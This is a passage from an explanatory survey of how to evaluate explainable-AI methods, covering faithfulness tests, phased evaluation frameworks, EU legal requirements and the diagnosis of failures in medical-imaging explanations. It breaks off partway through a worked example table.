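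Stefanowski describes ways of measuring how explanations change over time. One uses counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to an input that would alter the model's output. A group counterfactual is a single change that works for many similar cases. Suppose rejected applicants could get a loan by raising their income by 4 units and cutting their debt by 1, but after the model is updated they must raise income by 1 and cut debt by 4. The cosine similarity of the two changes is 8/17, or about 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores size, so it would miss an update that doubled both requirements.

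Another approach is to track prototypes, which are typical examples that represent the model's predictions, and measure how far they move. Both approaches can help locate a change in the data. They don't show whether the explanations are still faithful, because a faithful explanation should change when the model does. Stefanowski regards evaluation over time as one of the hardest open problems in the field.

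An organization that uses explanations could log the following quantities. The numbers are only examples.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Store the version of the model, the explanation software, its settings and its comparison data with every explanation | Which explanations an update affected |
| Overlap on fixed cases | After each update, explain the same 500 past cases again and count how many of the top six features stay the same | Changes caused by the update rather than by new cases |
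| Removal gap | Each week, replace the top six features with typical values in a sample of cases, and compare the effect on the output with that of replacing six random features | Whether the listed features still matter to the model |
| Feature frequency | Count how often each feature appears in explanations | Lists that have become nearly the same for every case |
| User behaviour | Record decision time, escalations and how often people open the explanation | Growing trust, neglect or extra work |
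| Results | Record agreement with correct outputs, agreement with wrong ones, and the cost of errors | Whether decisions are getting better or worse |

No single measure is enough to evaluate explanations. In interviews after the second fraud experiment, one analyst reported getting faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another expected to get faster by learning to trust them. Decision times alone would not distinguish these two reasons for speeding up.

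Results can also be hard to get. A shop that rejects a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate, so senior staff would have to investigate a random sample of rejections. To test whether the explanations themselves make a difference, the shop could hide them in a small random share of cases.

Neither fraud experiment provides evidence of this kind. The analysts judged past payments, so their decisions had no consequences, and they spent only a short time with each method. Unlike at work, they received no feedback on their mistakes. The results therefore can't show whether, over several months, people learn to use explanations better or stop reading them.

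### Judging a system by its explanations

Monitoring is hardest when nobody knows the right answers. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues propose measuring a system's performance by the quality of its explanations. Reviewers would rate each explanation on qualities such as soundness, coherence, clarity and persuasiveness, and the combined ratings would be the system's score. They compare this to science and law, where people assess a conclusion by examining the evidence and reasoning behind it.

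One demonstration used a clinical trial comparing an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia with a standard one. Language models wrote explanations of why the experimental drug was more effective, some deliberately sound but unclear and others clear but unsound. Other language models then rated the explanations on a five-point scale. GPT-4o mini gave the unsound explanations a 1 for soundness, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the role of a lay reader, gave them a 3 for soundness and a 4 for persuasiveness.

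The demonstration didn't include a system that predicted trial results, so it couldn't test whether better explanations go with better performance. It also illustrates a problem with the proposed definition, which is that a system could improve its score by writing better arguments for the same predictions. All the explanations in the demonstration supported the same claim, and how well a language model argued for that claim had no effect on whether it was true.

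The method can measure a system's reasoning only if the explanations are known to be faithful. Suppose a system predicts that trials will succeed whenever the sponsor is a large company, but its explanations discuss the biology of the drug. Reviewers might rate the explanations highly without learning that the system relies on the sponsor. A faithful explanation would mention the sponsor, and reviewers could then mark the system down. None of the proposed qualities tests faithfulness. Even "accuracy" refers to whether an argument presents its information truthfully, not to whether the system used that information.

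Even faithful explanations would not show how often the system is wrong, since a model can use the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. Groth and colleagues accept that their proposal assumes systems can provide suitable explanations. They support this assumption by citing laws and standards that call for explainability, but these requirements don't ensure that explanations are faithful.

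### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, in case C-203/22, concerns a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated very good credit, which appeared to contradict the assessment. The Austrian court asked, among other things, whether she had to be able to check that the decision was based on the information she received. It reasoned that a company could otherwise provide incorrect information.

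The Court considered this together with what an explanation must contain. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, it held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

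The words "actually applied" bear directly on faithfulness, because a convincing account of some other procedure would not meet the requirement. However, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release summarizing the ruling, mentions no faithfulness metric, minimum score or required explanation method. It suggests that companies could tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the data and running the model again.

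The customer normally has no such access. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a related right to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, even when a person makes the final decision. They can ask the organization using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not set a test of faithfulness either, so a bank or public authority still has to find its own evidence that its explanations accurately describe the model.

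## Putting the checks in order

A bank or hospital that wants evidence about its explanations could run deletion tests, build small networks with known answers, collect experts' outlines or run experiments with its staff. Doing all of this for every available explanation method would cost too much, so it has to decide which checks to run first and when to stop. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) propose an order, XAIHealth, for health care. Developers start with a trained model and a set of explanation methods, run machine-centred checks, then human-centred checks, and finally monitor the system in operation. If a check goes badly, they may have to return to the start and look for the cause.

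Amengual-Alcover and colleagues argue that the checks must come one after another because later results depend on earlier ones. If an explanation doesn't reflect why the model produced its output, it doesn't matter whether users trust it. The order also saves time, since a computer can run deletion tests on a dozen methods in days, while a dozen experiments with radiologists could take years.

### What each phase has to settle

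XAIHealth specifies few pass marks. The table lists suggested minimum standards, based on the known weaknesses of each kind of test. A "method" here means an explanation method with fixed settings, applied to one model.

| Phase | Question | Minimum evidence | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-centred | Do the explanations reflect what this model does? | The method finds the right answer on a simple model that works in a similar way. Its explanations change when the model's weights are random. Removing the features it ranks highest changes the output more than removing random ones. | The explanations ignore the model, or the method does no better than a random ranking on several tests |
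| Human-centred | Do the explanations help people understand the model or make decisions? | People do better with the explanations than with the output alone, and better than with a placebo | The study rules out a worthwhile benefit, or people accept more wrong outputs |
| Deployment | Do the explanations help the real users with real cases, and does this last? | A comparison with the output alone in the real task, including the cost of errors, followed by regular monitoring | Decisions get worse, or the explanations no longer match the model |

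The machine-centred phase needs several tests because a bad method can pass any one of them.

In the human-centred phase, researchers should decide in advance how much improvement would justify showing the explanation, and stop when the confidence interval excludes an improvement that large. A non-significant result isn't enough reason to stop, because a study as small as Nicolson and colleagues' can miss a worthwhile benefit.

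Evaluators should also run a small pilot first. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of animal photographs. In the pilot, the methods' different graphical styles confused people, so the survey's designer redrew all the explanations in one style. Otherwise people might have been choosing between drawing styles. The survey measured only which explanations people preferred, so it would not meet the minimum standard for this phase.

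If no method passes the checks, developers can try another type of explanation, switch to a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, or show the output alone. Showing the output alone can work well. Feedzai's fraud analysts did about as well with only the model's score as with explanations.

### A system that failed with its users

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues tried XAIHealth on a ResNet18 network trained to recognize COVID-19 pneumonia, using 2,048 chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain. The network was right 80% of the time. They used Grad-CAM to produce the heatmaps.

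They consider faithfulness the most important machine-centred quality, but they did not test it because they found no metric reliable enough for a real model. They tested stability instead, by comparing changes in the heatmap with small changes in the X-ray. The average score was 0.082, where 0 is best, and they had decided to accept anything up to 0.1.

Next, specialists rated their trust in the diagnosis and heatmap together. The measure combined their trust with whether the model was right, and a score of 1 would have meant complete trust. The paper lists results for two users, who scored 0.165 and 0.026. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues judged the system unsuitable for real use and returned it to the start of the process.

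The case shows that a phased process can stop a weak system before it reaches patients. But if trust doesn't matter until the explanation is known to be faithful, the trust test came too early. A heatmap that never changed would have scored perfectly on the stability test. The specialists may also have been right to be wary, since the model was wrong in one case out of five. The developers would have learned more by running several imperfect faithfulness tests, and rejecting the method only if it clearly failed them, than by running none.

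### No overall score

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues want to evaluate systems "holistically". This could suggest a single overall grade, which would be misleading. Take the husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf because of the snow, and give a heatmap 1 point for each quality it has and 0 for each it lacks. Suppose that both possible heatmaps are stable:

| | Faithful | Plausible | Stable | Average |
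|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Highlights the muzzle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The true and false explanations get the same grade. An evaluation is holistic in a useful sense if it covers every phase and a good score in one phase doesn't make up for a failure in another.

*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) gives the reason for evaluating explanation methods in phases. An explanation method provides information that is supposed to improve someone's understanding, and that understanding is supposed to serve a further goal, such as better decisions or justified trust. Any of these steps can fail. Accurate information may be too hard to follow, and people who report that they understand a system may answer questions about it wrongly.

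Testing only the final goal isn't enough either. If trust rises, the cause may be better understanding or just the appearance of a justification, and if it doesn't rise, the test won't show why. Speith and Langer also sorted a sample of existing evaluation methods by the step they test and found no purely computational method for the final goals, which suggests that machine-centred checks can't replace the later phases. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers systems that support clinical decisions, likewise advises against relying on tests without people or on experiments with simplified tasks to fully evaluate a system that is ready for use.

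Software engineers face a similar problem, and Sokol and Vogt borrow their four levels of testing. For LIME heatmaps of a pneumonia model, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One component | The code that greys out a patch leaves the rest of the X-ray unchanged |
| Integration test | Several components together | The patches, the altered copies and the linear fit together recover the rule of a hand-built network |
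| System test | The whole application | The hospital's software lays the right heatmap over the right X-ray within a few seconds |
| Acceptance test | The users' needs | Radiologists make better decisions with the heatmap |

A component can be faulty even when the final picture looks normal, as with the misplaced normalization step in the Captum library.

The analogy with software testing is limited. A software test compares a result with the expected one, but nobody knows the right explanation for the pneumonia model. LIME could pass every unit and integration test and still explain that model incorrectly, so the machine-centred phase also needs indirect tests on the model itself.

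### Plausibility before faithfulness

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose a more detailed order. They would test stability first, then plausibility, faithfulness and finally usefulness. Only the usefulness test requires new studies with people, so medical experts would spend time only on methods that had passed the other three.

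Lago and colleagues also designed a scorecard that could accompany a medical device. One part describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known limitations and how the developers validated it. The other gives the method's results on the four criteria.

The researchers demonstrated the criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a detector on lesions with a 7 mm radius and tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two kinds of heatmap. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the network's feature maps, while Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network and measures how much each removal affects the output.

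The heatmaps changed noticeably with the simulated X-ray dose and image rotation, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen-CAM, and Lago and colleagues also judged it more faithful. They did not test usefulness. They also set no thresholds, so neither method could pass or fail. The example therefore shows how to measure three of the criteria, but not how well the order filters out bad methods.

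One of their examples of high faithfulness is also doubtful. When they removed the region with the highest attribution, the heatmap changed a lot but the detector's output stayed the same. They treat the change in the heatmap as evidence of faithfulness. Under a deletion test, the unchanged output would be evidence against it, because removing the region that a faithful heatmap ranks highest should change the output.

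A more serious problem is that testing plausibility before faithfulness can favour explanations that look right but misrepresent the model. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A method that produced faithful heatmaps would highlight that information, fail the plausibility test and be rejected before anyone tested its faithfulness. A method that highlighted the tumour whatever the model was doing would pass. The faithfulness test should then catch it, but the method that could have exposed the classifier's flaw would already have been rejected.

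Lago and colleagues put plausibility early because they think an implausible explanation may lack meaningful insight, whatever its connection to the model. But for the flawed classifier, the implausible explanation contains the most important insight. They do advise evaluating plausibility and faithfulness independently. A developer could do this by recording plausibility without using it to reject any method.

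Starting with stability carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because the instability may come from the model. A poor score should therefore prompt a closer look rather than immediate rejection.

### Sixteen heatmap methods and one gatekeeper

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, put faithfulness before plausibility. Their guidelines begin with the form of the explanation, such as a heatmap or a set of similar cases. Clinicians must be able to understand this form, and it must fit how they reason. Developers then test the methods that produce it for faithfulness, which Jin and colleagues call the "gatekeeper" for testing whether plausibility tracks correctness. The last criterion is speed. Three of the four researchers later argued against plausibility as a goal in *The XAI alignment problem*.

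Jin and colleagues applied the guidelines to 16 heatmap methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours called gliomas and detecting tears in the knee's meniscus. Both tasks use several MRI images of each patient.

| Criterion | Verdict on the heatmap methods |
|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the form | Met |
| The form fits clinical reasoning | Partly met |
| Faithfulness | Not met |
| Plausibility tracks correctness | Not met |
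| Speed | Mostly met |

The judgments on form came from a study with 30 neurosurgeons. The neurosurgeons understood that a heatmap marks the regions that matter to the model, but the highlighted areas still puzzled them. A heatmap doesn't describe what is abnormal in those areas.

To measure faithfulness, Jin and colleagues ran a deletion test with random removal as the control. Their score is the area under the random curve minus the area under the ranked curve, so a method that does no better than chance scores 0. On gliomas, the best methods scored about 0.5. On knees, all 12 methods they could test scored between −0.05 and 0. The rankings on the two tasks correlated at only 0.24, which was not significant.

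They also built synthetic brain scans in which they controlled which features mattered. The ranking of methods on these scans had a correlation of −0.05 with the removal ranking on real glioma patients. The synthetic scans also used a different network, which may explain part of the mismatch. Either way, success on a known-answer test did not predict which method would work best on the real model, so developers need to test methods on the real model as well.

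Plausibility was little help in finding errors. On gliomas, occlusion had a median plausibility of 0.55 for right outputs and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. On knees, no method showed a significant difference. Jin and colleagues note that this test means less for methods that have already failed on faithfulness, so a developer following the phases could have skipped it.

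They conclude that none of the 16 methods is suitable for clinical use. This is well supported for the knee model but stricter than the phases require for the glioma model, because a hospital that only grades gliomas doesn't need a method that also works on knees. Five methods did far better than chance on the glioma model. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, but a hospital could reasonably have tested others further. Some might still have been too slow. Shapley value sampling took about 37 minutes per glioma scan, compared with less than a second for Grad-CAM.

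### Defining the use first

The guidelines also address another objection to the phases, that developers who start with computational tests may perfect an answer nobody needs. For example, a heatmap can accurately mark the right region when the neurosurgeon wants to know what is wrong with the tissue. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly argues for deciding who an explanation is for, what it should cover and how to present it before building anything. Chen and Talwalkar's workflow also starts from a specific use.

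The carmaker BMW provides an example from outside medicine. After a warranty runs out, BMW sometimes pays part of a repair bill as a gesture of goodwill, and a model recommends a share between 0% and 100%. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, describe how they added explanations in six phases:

1. Identify the people with an interest in the system.
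2. Find out which type of explanation they want.
3. Design the display.
4. Build the software.
5. Test the explanations computationally.
6. Survey the users.

Asking people first changed Haas and colleagues' plan. The 36 people who answered the first survey rated attributions for individual cases highest, although the researchers had expected staff to prefer rules because the company already used a rule-based system. In the second survey, with 23 people, the favourite display was a text listing the features for and against a payment, which also surprised the researchers.

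The computational tests of KernelSHAP gave mixed results. Removing features in order of importance increased the model's error quickly, which supports the ranking. To test stability, the researchers made tiny changes to a case, such as changing the car's age by one month. The two most important features changed in at most 4% of cases, but the top five changed in about half. Haas and colleagues accepted this because the top two rarely changed. However, their cut-offs for the text would include about four features on each side, so the staff could see many of these changes.

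The evidence from users is weaker. Staff agreed that the explanations increased their trust, would make them faster and would lead them to follow the recommendation. Nobody measured whether their decisions improved or compared the explanations with the recommendation alone. If an explanation makes staff follow a recommendation, that could even be a warning sign of over-reliance, a risk Haas and colleagues acknowledge.

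Preferences alone are also a poor way to define a use. In the first survey, people rated every type of explanation as useful, and Haas and colleagues suspect that many did not understand how the types differed. A better definition would include the decision the explanation should improve, how to measure the improvement, and the simplest alternative to compare it with. For BMW, it might be "help assessors spot recommendations that break company policy, compared with seeing the percentage alone".

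The objection therefore adds a step before the machine-centred phase but does not change the order of the tests. If the simple alternative is sufficient, developers can stop before testing any explanation method.

### The cost of a wrong rejection

Computational scores may not predict how useful a method is to people. Colin and colleagues found at best a weak relation between deletion scores and usefulness. If that holds generally, a developer who tests only the three highest-scoring methods with users may leave out the most useful one. The machine-centred phase should therefore be used to reject methods that clearly fail, but not to rank the rest.

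This example uses invented numbers. A hospital has twelve candidate methods. Exactly one is both faithful and useful, but nobody knows which. For each method, computational tests cost €1,000 and a study with radiologists costs €50,000. We assume for now that the radiologist studies always identify the useful method.

The hospital considers two versions of the computational screen. The strict version keeps the useful method 80% of the time and lets through an average of three of the eleven useless ones, while the lenient version keeps the useful method 95% of the time but lets through six useless ones. With the strict screen, an average of 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 methods reach the radiologists, so the total cost averages €12,000 + 3.8 × €50,000 = €202,000.

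The last two columns show the average net gain, which is the value of the useful method times the chance of finding it, minus the cost.

| Plan | Average cost | Chance of missing the useful method | Net gain if it is worth €500,000 | Net gain if it is worth €2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study all twelve | €600,000 | 0% | −€100,000 | €1,400,000 |
| Lenient screen | €359,500 | 5% | €115,500 | €1,540,500 |
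| Strict screen | €202,000 | 20% | €198,000 | €1,398,000 |
| Pick four at random | €200,000 | 67% | −€33,000 | €467,000 |

The strict screen is best if the useful method is worth €500,000, and the lenient one is best if it is worth €2 million. The two screens are equally good at €1.05 million, where the lenient screen's extra cost of €157,500 equals the value of its 15-percentage-point better chance of keeping the useful method. Studying all twelve methods is worthwhile only if the useful method is worth more than about €4.8 million.

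In the bottom row, the screen has no relation to usefulness. In that case, the hospital would do as well by choosing four methods at random, and would save the €12,000 for the computational tests.

Screening is also useful because real user studies can give wrong results. Suppose each study has an independent 5% chance of making a useless method look useful. Testing eleven useless methods then gives a 43% chance of at least one false success, compared with 14% for three.

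In practice, the hospital wouldn't know how often its screen rejects a useful method, because rejected methods never reach the radiologists. It could get some evidence by occasionally including one of them in a user study. It should also require a method to fail several different tests before rejecting it, since any single test can be wrong.

A method can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional punctuation method, for example, improves decisions but would fail the screen. If the hospital wants to know how the model works, it is right to reject the method. If it only wants a warning about likely errors, it can test the method for that purpose and present it as a warning rather than an explanation.

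### When to go back

Evidence from any phase can go out of date. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues tell developers to start over after a problem, but after a planned change it takes less work to return to the earliest phase that the change affects.

A new version of the model requires new machine-centred checks, because the old results describe a different model. Some human-centred results may carry over if the display stays the same, unless the new model makes different kinds of errors, which people may not notice. New data also require new machine-centred checks, because the explanation method's comparison values may be outdated. If the hospital gives the same heatmaps to nurses instead of radiologists, the faithfulness results still hold and only the later phases need repeating.

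Developers can easily overlook a change that the explanations themselves led to. Stefanowski describes DetoxAI, a system that used saliency maps to find bias in networks that classify photographs of faces. In one dataset, neckties were closely linked to gender, and the networks consistently labelled people wearing them as not smiling. The researchers modified the trained networks to remove the unwanted concept, then inspected new saliency maps to see whether the repair had worked.

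If a map no longer highlights the necktie, the network may now ignore the necktie, or the explanation method may have stopped showing its influence. Evidence that the maps were faithful before the repair doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the repair changed the network. The researchers also measured the fairness of the networks' outputs, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the saliency maps. Fairness improved with most of the repair techniques.

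## Tracing a failure to the model, the method, the test or the reader

Most poor test results, like the necktie maps, leave the evaluator unsure whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. The test and the reader can also be at fault.

### The bird example

In Akhavan Rahnama's example, a ResNet labels a photograph "indigo bunting", a small blue bird. Suppose LIME correctly gives high scores to the patches covering the bird's body. An evaluator deletes those patches, and the network still labels the picture a bird. The evaluator concludes that the body didn't matter and blames LIME. Akhavan Rahnama instead blames the network for giving an unreliable answer about the altered picture.

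That conclusion may also be premature. The head and tail might be enough for the network to assign the label, just as either input was enough for the max function. LIME and the network would then both be right, and the evaluator would have misread the test. The result also depends on which output the evaluator checks. ImageNet has classes for particular kinds of bird but none for birds in general. If the label changed from indigo bunting to another species, deleting the body did change the output that LIME had explained.

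Akhavan Rahnama finds the same problem in most other tests:

| Test | Poor result | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The output hardly changes | The network handles the altered image badly |
| Stability | Slight noise changes the explanation | The model itself changes sharply at that point, for example near the boundary between two classes |
| Retraining | Accuracy holds up after removal | The new network doesn't represent the original one |
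| Synthetic data | The explanation doesn't match the rule behind the data | The network learned a different rule |
| Randomized weights | The explanation stays the same | Some of the network's behaviour survives |
| Predicting the model's output | People predict badly | People misunderstand the data or the task |
| Agreement with experts | The explanation highlights other regions | The network solves the task differently |

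His argument about randomized weights is the weakest. He cites evidence that networks can learn from random or corrupted labels, but those networks had been trained, whereas a network with entirely random weights has learned nothing. Binder and colleagues' results for partly randomized networks support his point better.

Tests on transparent models largely avoid this problem. With a logistic regression, the evaluator can read the reference answer from the model's terms without altering the input or the model. If an explanation doesn't match that answer, either the explanation method failed or the reference answer was unsuitable. With deep networks, the cause of a mismatch remains uncertain, as it did when Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines.

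An audit of explanations written by language models shows how often evaluators could blame the explaining model for faults in the test. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe what activates particular features inside a language model. Another language model, the judge, scored the descriptions against reference labels. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed more than half of the failures to the test, with 43.5% due to poor reference labels and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to provide enough examples, and only 27% were clear errors by the explaining model.

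### Failures in the system and in the user

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) divide failures into those of the system, meaning the model and the explanation method, and those of the user. A system failure can be a misleading explanation or a contradiction. An explanation is misleading if it is unfaithful or accompanies a wrong output. A contradiction occurs when parts of one explanation compete with each other, one method gives unstable explanations of similar cases, or several methods give incompatible explanations of the same case.

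User failures can occur even when the output is right and the explanation is faithful. The explanation's format may not match what the user needs. In one study that Bove and colleagues cite, many doctors wanted to see alternative hypotheses instead of the features behind a diagnosis. The content may also conflict with what an expert already knows. Users may also make biased inferences, for instance by forming an opinion from the first explanation they see.

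These failures can combine. Suppose a bank gives two similar loan applicants very different explanations. The model's behavior may change abruptly between the two cases, LIME's random sampling may add noise, and the loan officer may give less weight than the model does to the differences between the applicants. Fixing the sampling would solve only part of the problem. Bove and colleagues also criticize changing the model to suit the explanation method, for example by training it so that LIME and SHAP agree. An explanation method is meant to provide information about the model, so it is odd to redesign the model around the method.

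Their typology overrates methods defined by a formula, such as Grad-CAM, by classifying them as faithful by design. Guided Backpropagation also follows a fixed rule, yet it failed the randomization test of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues.

Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness before anything else, but leave a full diagnostic procedure to future work. The following order is one way to do it:

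1. Change the input realistically and watch the model's output.
2. Keep the model and change the explanation method.
3. Keep the explanation method and apply it to a model with a planted, known cue.
4. Check whether the test used unnatural inputs.
5. Ask readers what they took the explanation to mean.

### Change the input and watch the model

The heatmap suggests which part of the input to change, but the effect of changing it doesn't depend on any explanation method. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), for example, saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The style of these markers differed between the X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19.

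The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other kind lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Testing the networks on data from new hospitals would not have exposed every shortcut, because some, such as the patient's position, also worked on that data.

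Image generators can make changes that cutting and pasting can't. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built RadCF, which redraws an X-ray as it might have looked if one property had been different. They trained ten networks to detect fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly the fluid was linked to the direction of the X-ray beam in each network's training data. When RadCF changed the apparent direction, 11% of predictions changed for the network trained without a link and 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. The networks' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing didn't reveal the reliance on beam direction.

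The increase from 11% to 47% is better evidence than either figure alone. In a separate test of RadCF, another classifier found the original fluid status in only about 73% of the X-rays whose direction had changed. The classifier makes mistakes, but some edits probably also altered the signs of disease. Any such comparison therefore needs a network that doesn't rely on the suspected cue.

### Change the method, then the model

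If the edit has little effect, the evaluator can explain the same output with methods that work on different principles, such as Grad-CAM and occlusion. Because the model is the same, any difference must come from the methods or their settings. Splitting Elangovan and Ting's overlap scores separated method effects from network effects in a similar way. If only one method highlights the marker, that method is probably at fault, unless it measures something different from the others. If every method highlights the marker, they may still share a weakness.

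A planted cue can reveal such a weakness. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then trained networks to sort X-rays by bone age. To confirm that a network used the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. If this changed more than 85% of the answers to "pre-puberty", they counted the network as relying on the tag. In networks they counted as normal, less than 10% of the answers changed.

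The researchers used SSIM, a similarity measure on which 1 means identical, to compare the saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the plain gradient, the average score was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. On photographs of dogs, the maps matched the ideal better when the network ignored the tag, scoring 0.76, compared with 0.71 when it relied on the tag. SSIM has known flaws, but Clark and colleagues found much the same with watermarks on cats and dogs.

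Testing only networks that use the tag would have made the gradient look reliable. An evaluator needs two networks, one trained with an informative cue and one without, and both should match the real model's design and training data as closely as possible. If the method highlights the cue in both networks, the same highlight on the real model is weak evidence that the model uses the cue.

### Check the test itself

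Unnatural inputs can make a sound explanation fail a test. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that blacking out pixels pushes a network's outputs towards unrelated classes. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant regions of a scan makes the model more likely to predict "healthy", even when the tumour is still visible. The same bias can also spoil the explanation itself. In the 2022 paper, it made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

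Inpainting software, which fills a hole with plausible content, can produce more natural images, but evaluators have to check the results. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four inpainting models for use with a seal detector, and two of them often left unrealistic or incomplete fills. Realistic fills can also mislead evaluators. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that a generator asked to replace the snow behind a wolf may paint more snow. The output of the model being explained would then stay the same, and the evaluator would wrongly blame a heatmap that had correctly highlighted the snow.

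The shape of the removed region can also cause problems by giving away the class, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes. A wolf-shaped hole might do this. Evaluators must also choose which class's score to follow, which matters in the bird example. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, notes that this choice can affect the result, as can the size of the removed regions and what replaces them.

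Stability tests need a similar check. In one demonstration in *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a network misclassified about half of the copies of an image after slight random noise was added. A test that included the misclassified copies would have compared explanations of different outputs. Kiourti and colleagues propose using only altered images that the network assigns to the same class with a similar score. They tried this on well-trained and poorly trained networks. For chest X-rays, an older stability score ranked Guided Backpropagation third on the well-trained network and last on the poorly trained one, while their new score ranked the methods in the same order on both.

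A constant order doesn't prove that the score measures only the explanation method. The gradient of the max function can correctly change between two nearby points with the same output, and the new test would still penalize it for that change.

### Ask what readers concluded

Readers can misinterpret a correct heatmap. *ExSum* (2022) argues that people invariably generalize from explanations of single cases. If a map highlights a hospital's watermark on one X-ray, they conclude that the model relies on the watermark wherever it appears. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another common mistake, reading attributions as causal effects. A patient might see a high score for weight and conclude that losing weight would lower the risk of disease.

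A hospital can test for these mistakes by asking radiologists three questions about a heatmap. What would happen to the output if the marker were absent? Would the same happen with other X-rays? Does the map show where the disease is?

The 2022 study with the planted tags also had 200 people decide whether to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median recommendation for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. A 3 is closer to indecision than to rejection. Warning people about such cues didn't change either median. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance.

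On the dog photographs, SmoothGrad's maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when it used it, so the readers were not solely to blame. Those who hesitated may have been responding sensibly to an uninformative map.

### What the results suggest

| Result | Likely cause | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Realistically removing an irrelevant highlighted region changes the output far more than control edits do | The model relies on the wrong cue, and the explanation is right about it | The model's developers should retrain it |
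| Removing either of two cues changes little, but removing both changes the output a lot | Either cue is sufficient, so removing only one was misleading | The evaluators should test combinations, and the developers should deal with both cues |
| Removal changes little, other cues have been ruled out, and the method also highlights the cue in a network that ignores it | The explanation method | The team that runs the explanation software should replace the method |
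| Editing unimportant regions also changes the output a lot | The test | The evaluators should find a more realistic edit |
| The explanation matches the edits, but readers misinterpret it until they see a clearer display | The display | The designers should change it |
| Readers still misinterpret the explanation with a clearer display | The readers' understanding | The hospital should train its users |

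More than one row can apply. For example, a network may rely on a marker, and the display may also lead radiologists to think the marker is a sign of disease.

### A text marker on a chest X-ray

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, and the heatmap highlights the letter R in a corner. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Grad-CAM similarly highlighted an R on a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. The developers concluded that the model relied heavily on the letter, and suggested that hospitals in badly affected regions might use machines that add it automatically. This is plausible, but a heatmap alone can't establish it.

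The hospital therefore edits the X-ray. The table gives invented results for three possible networks. The second cue is a dark border that, like the marker, appears mostly on X-rays from one hospital.

| Edit | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Change an unimportant patch of the same size | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Remove the marker | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
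| Remove the border | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Remove both | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

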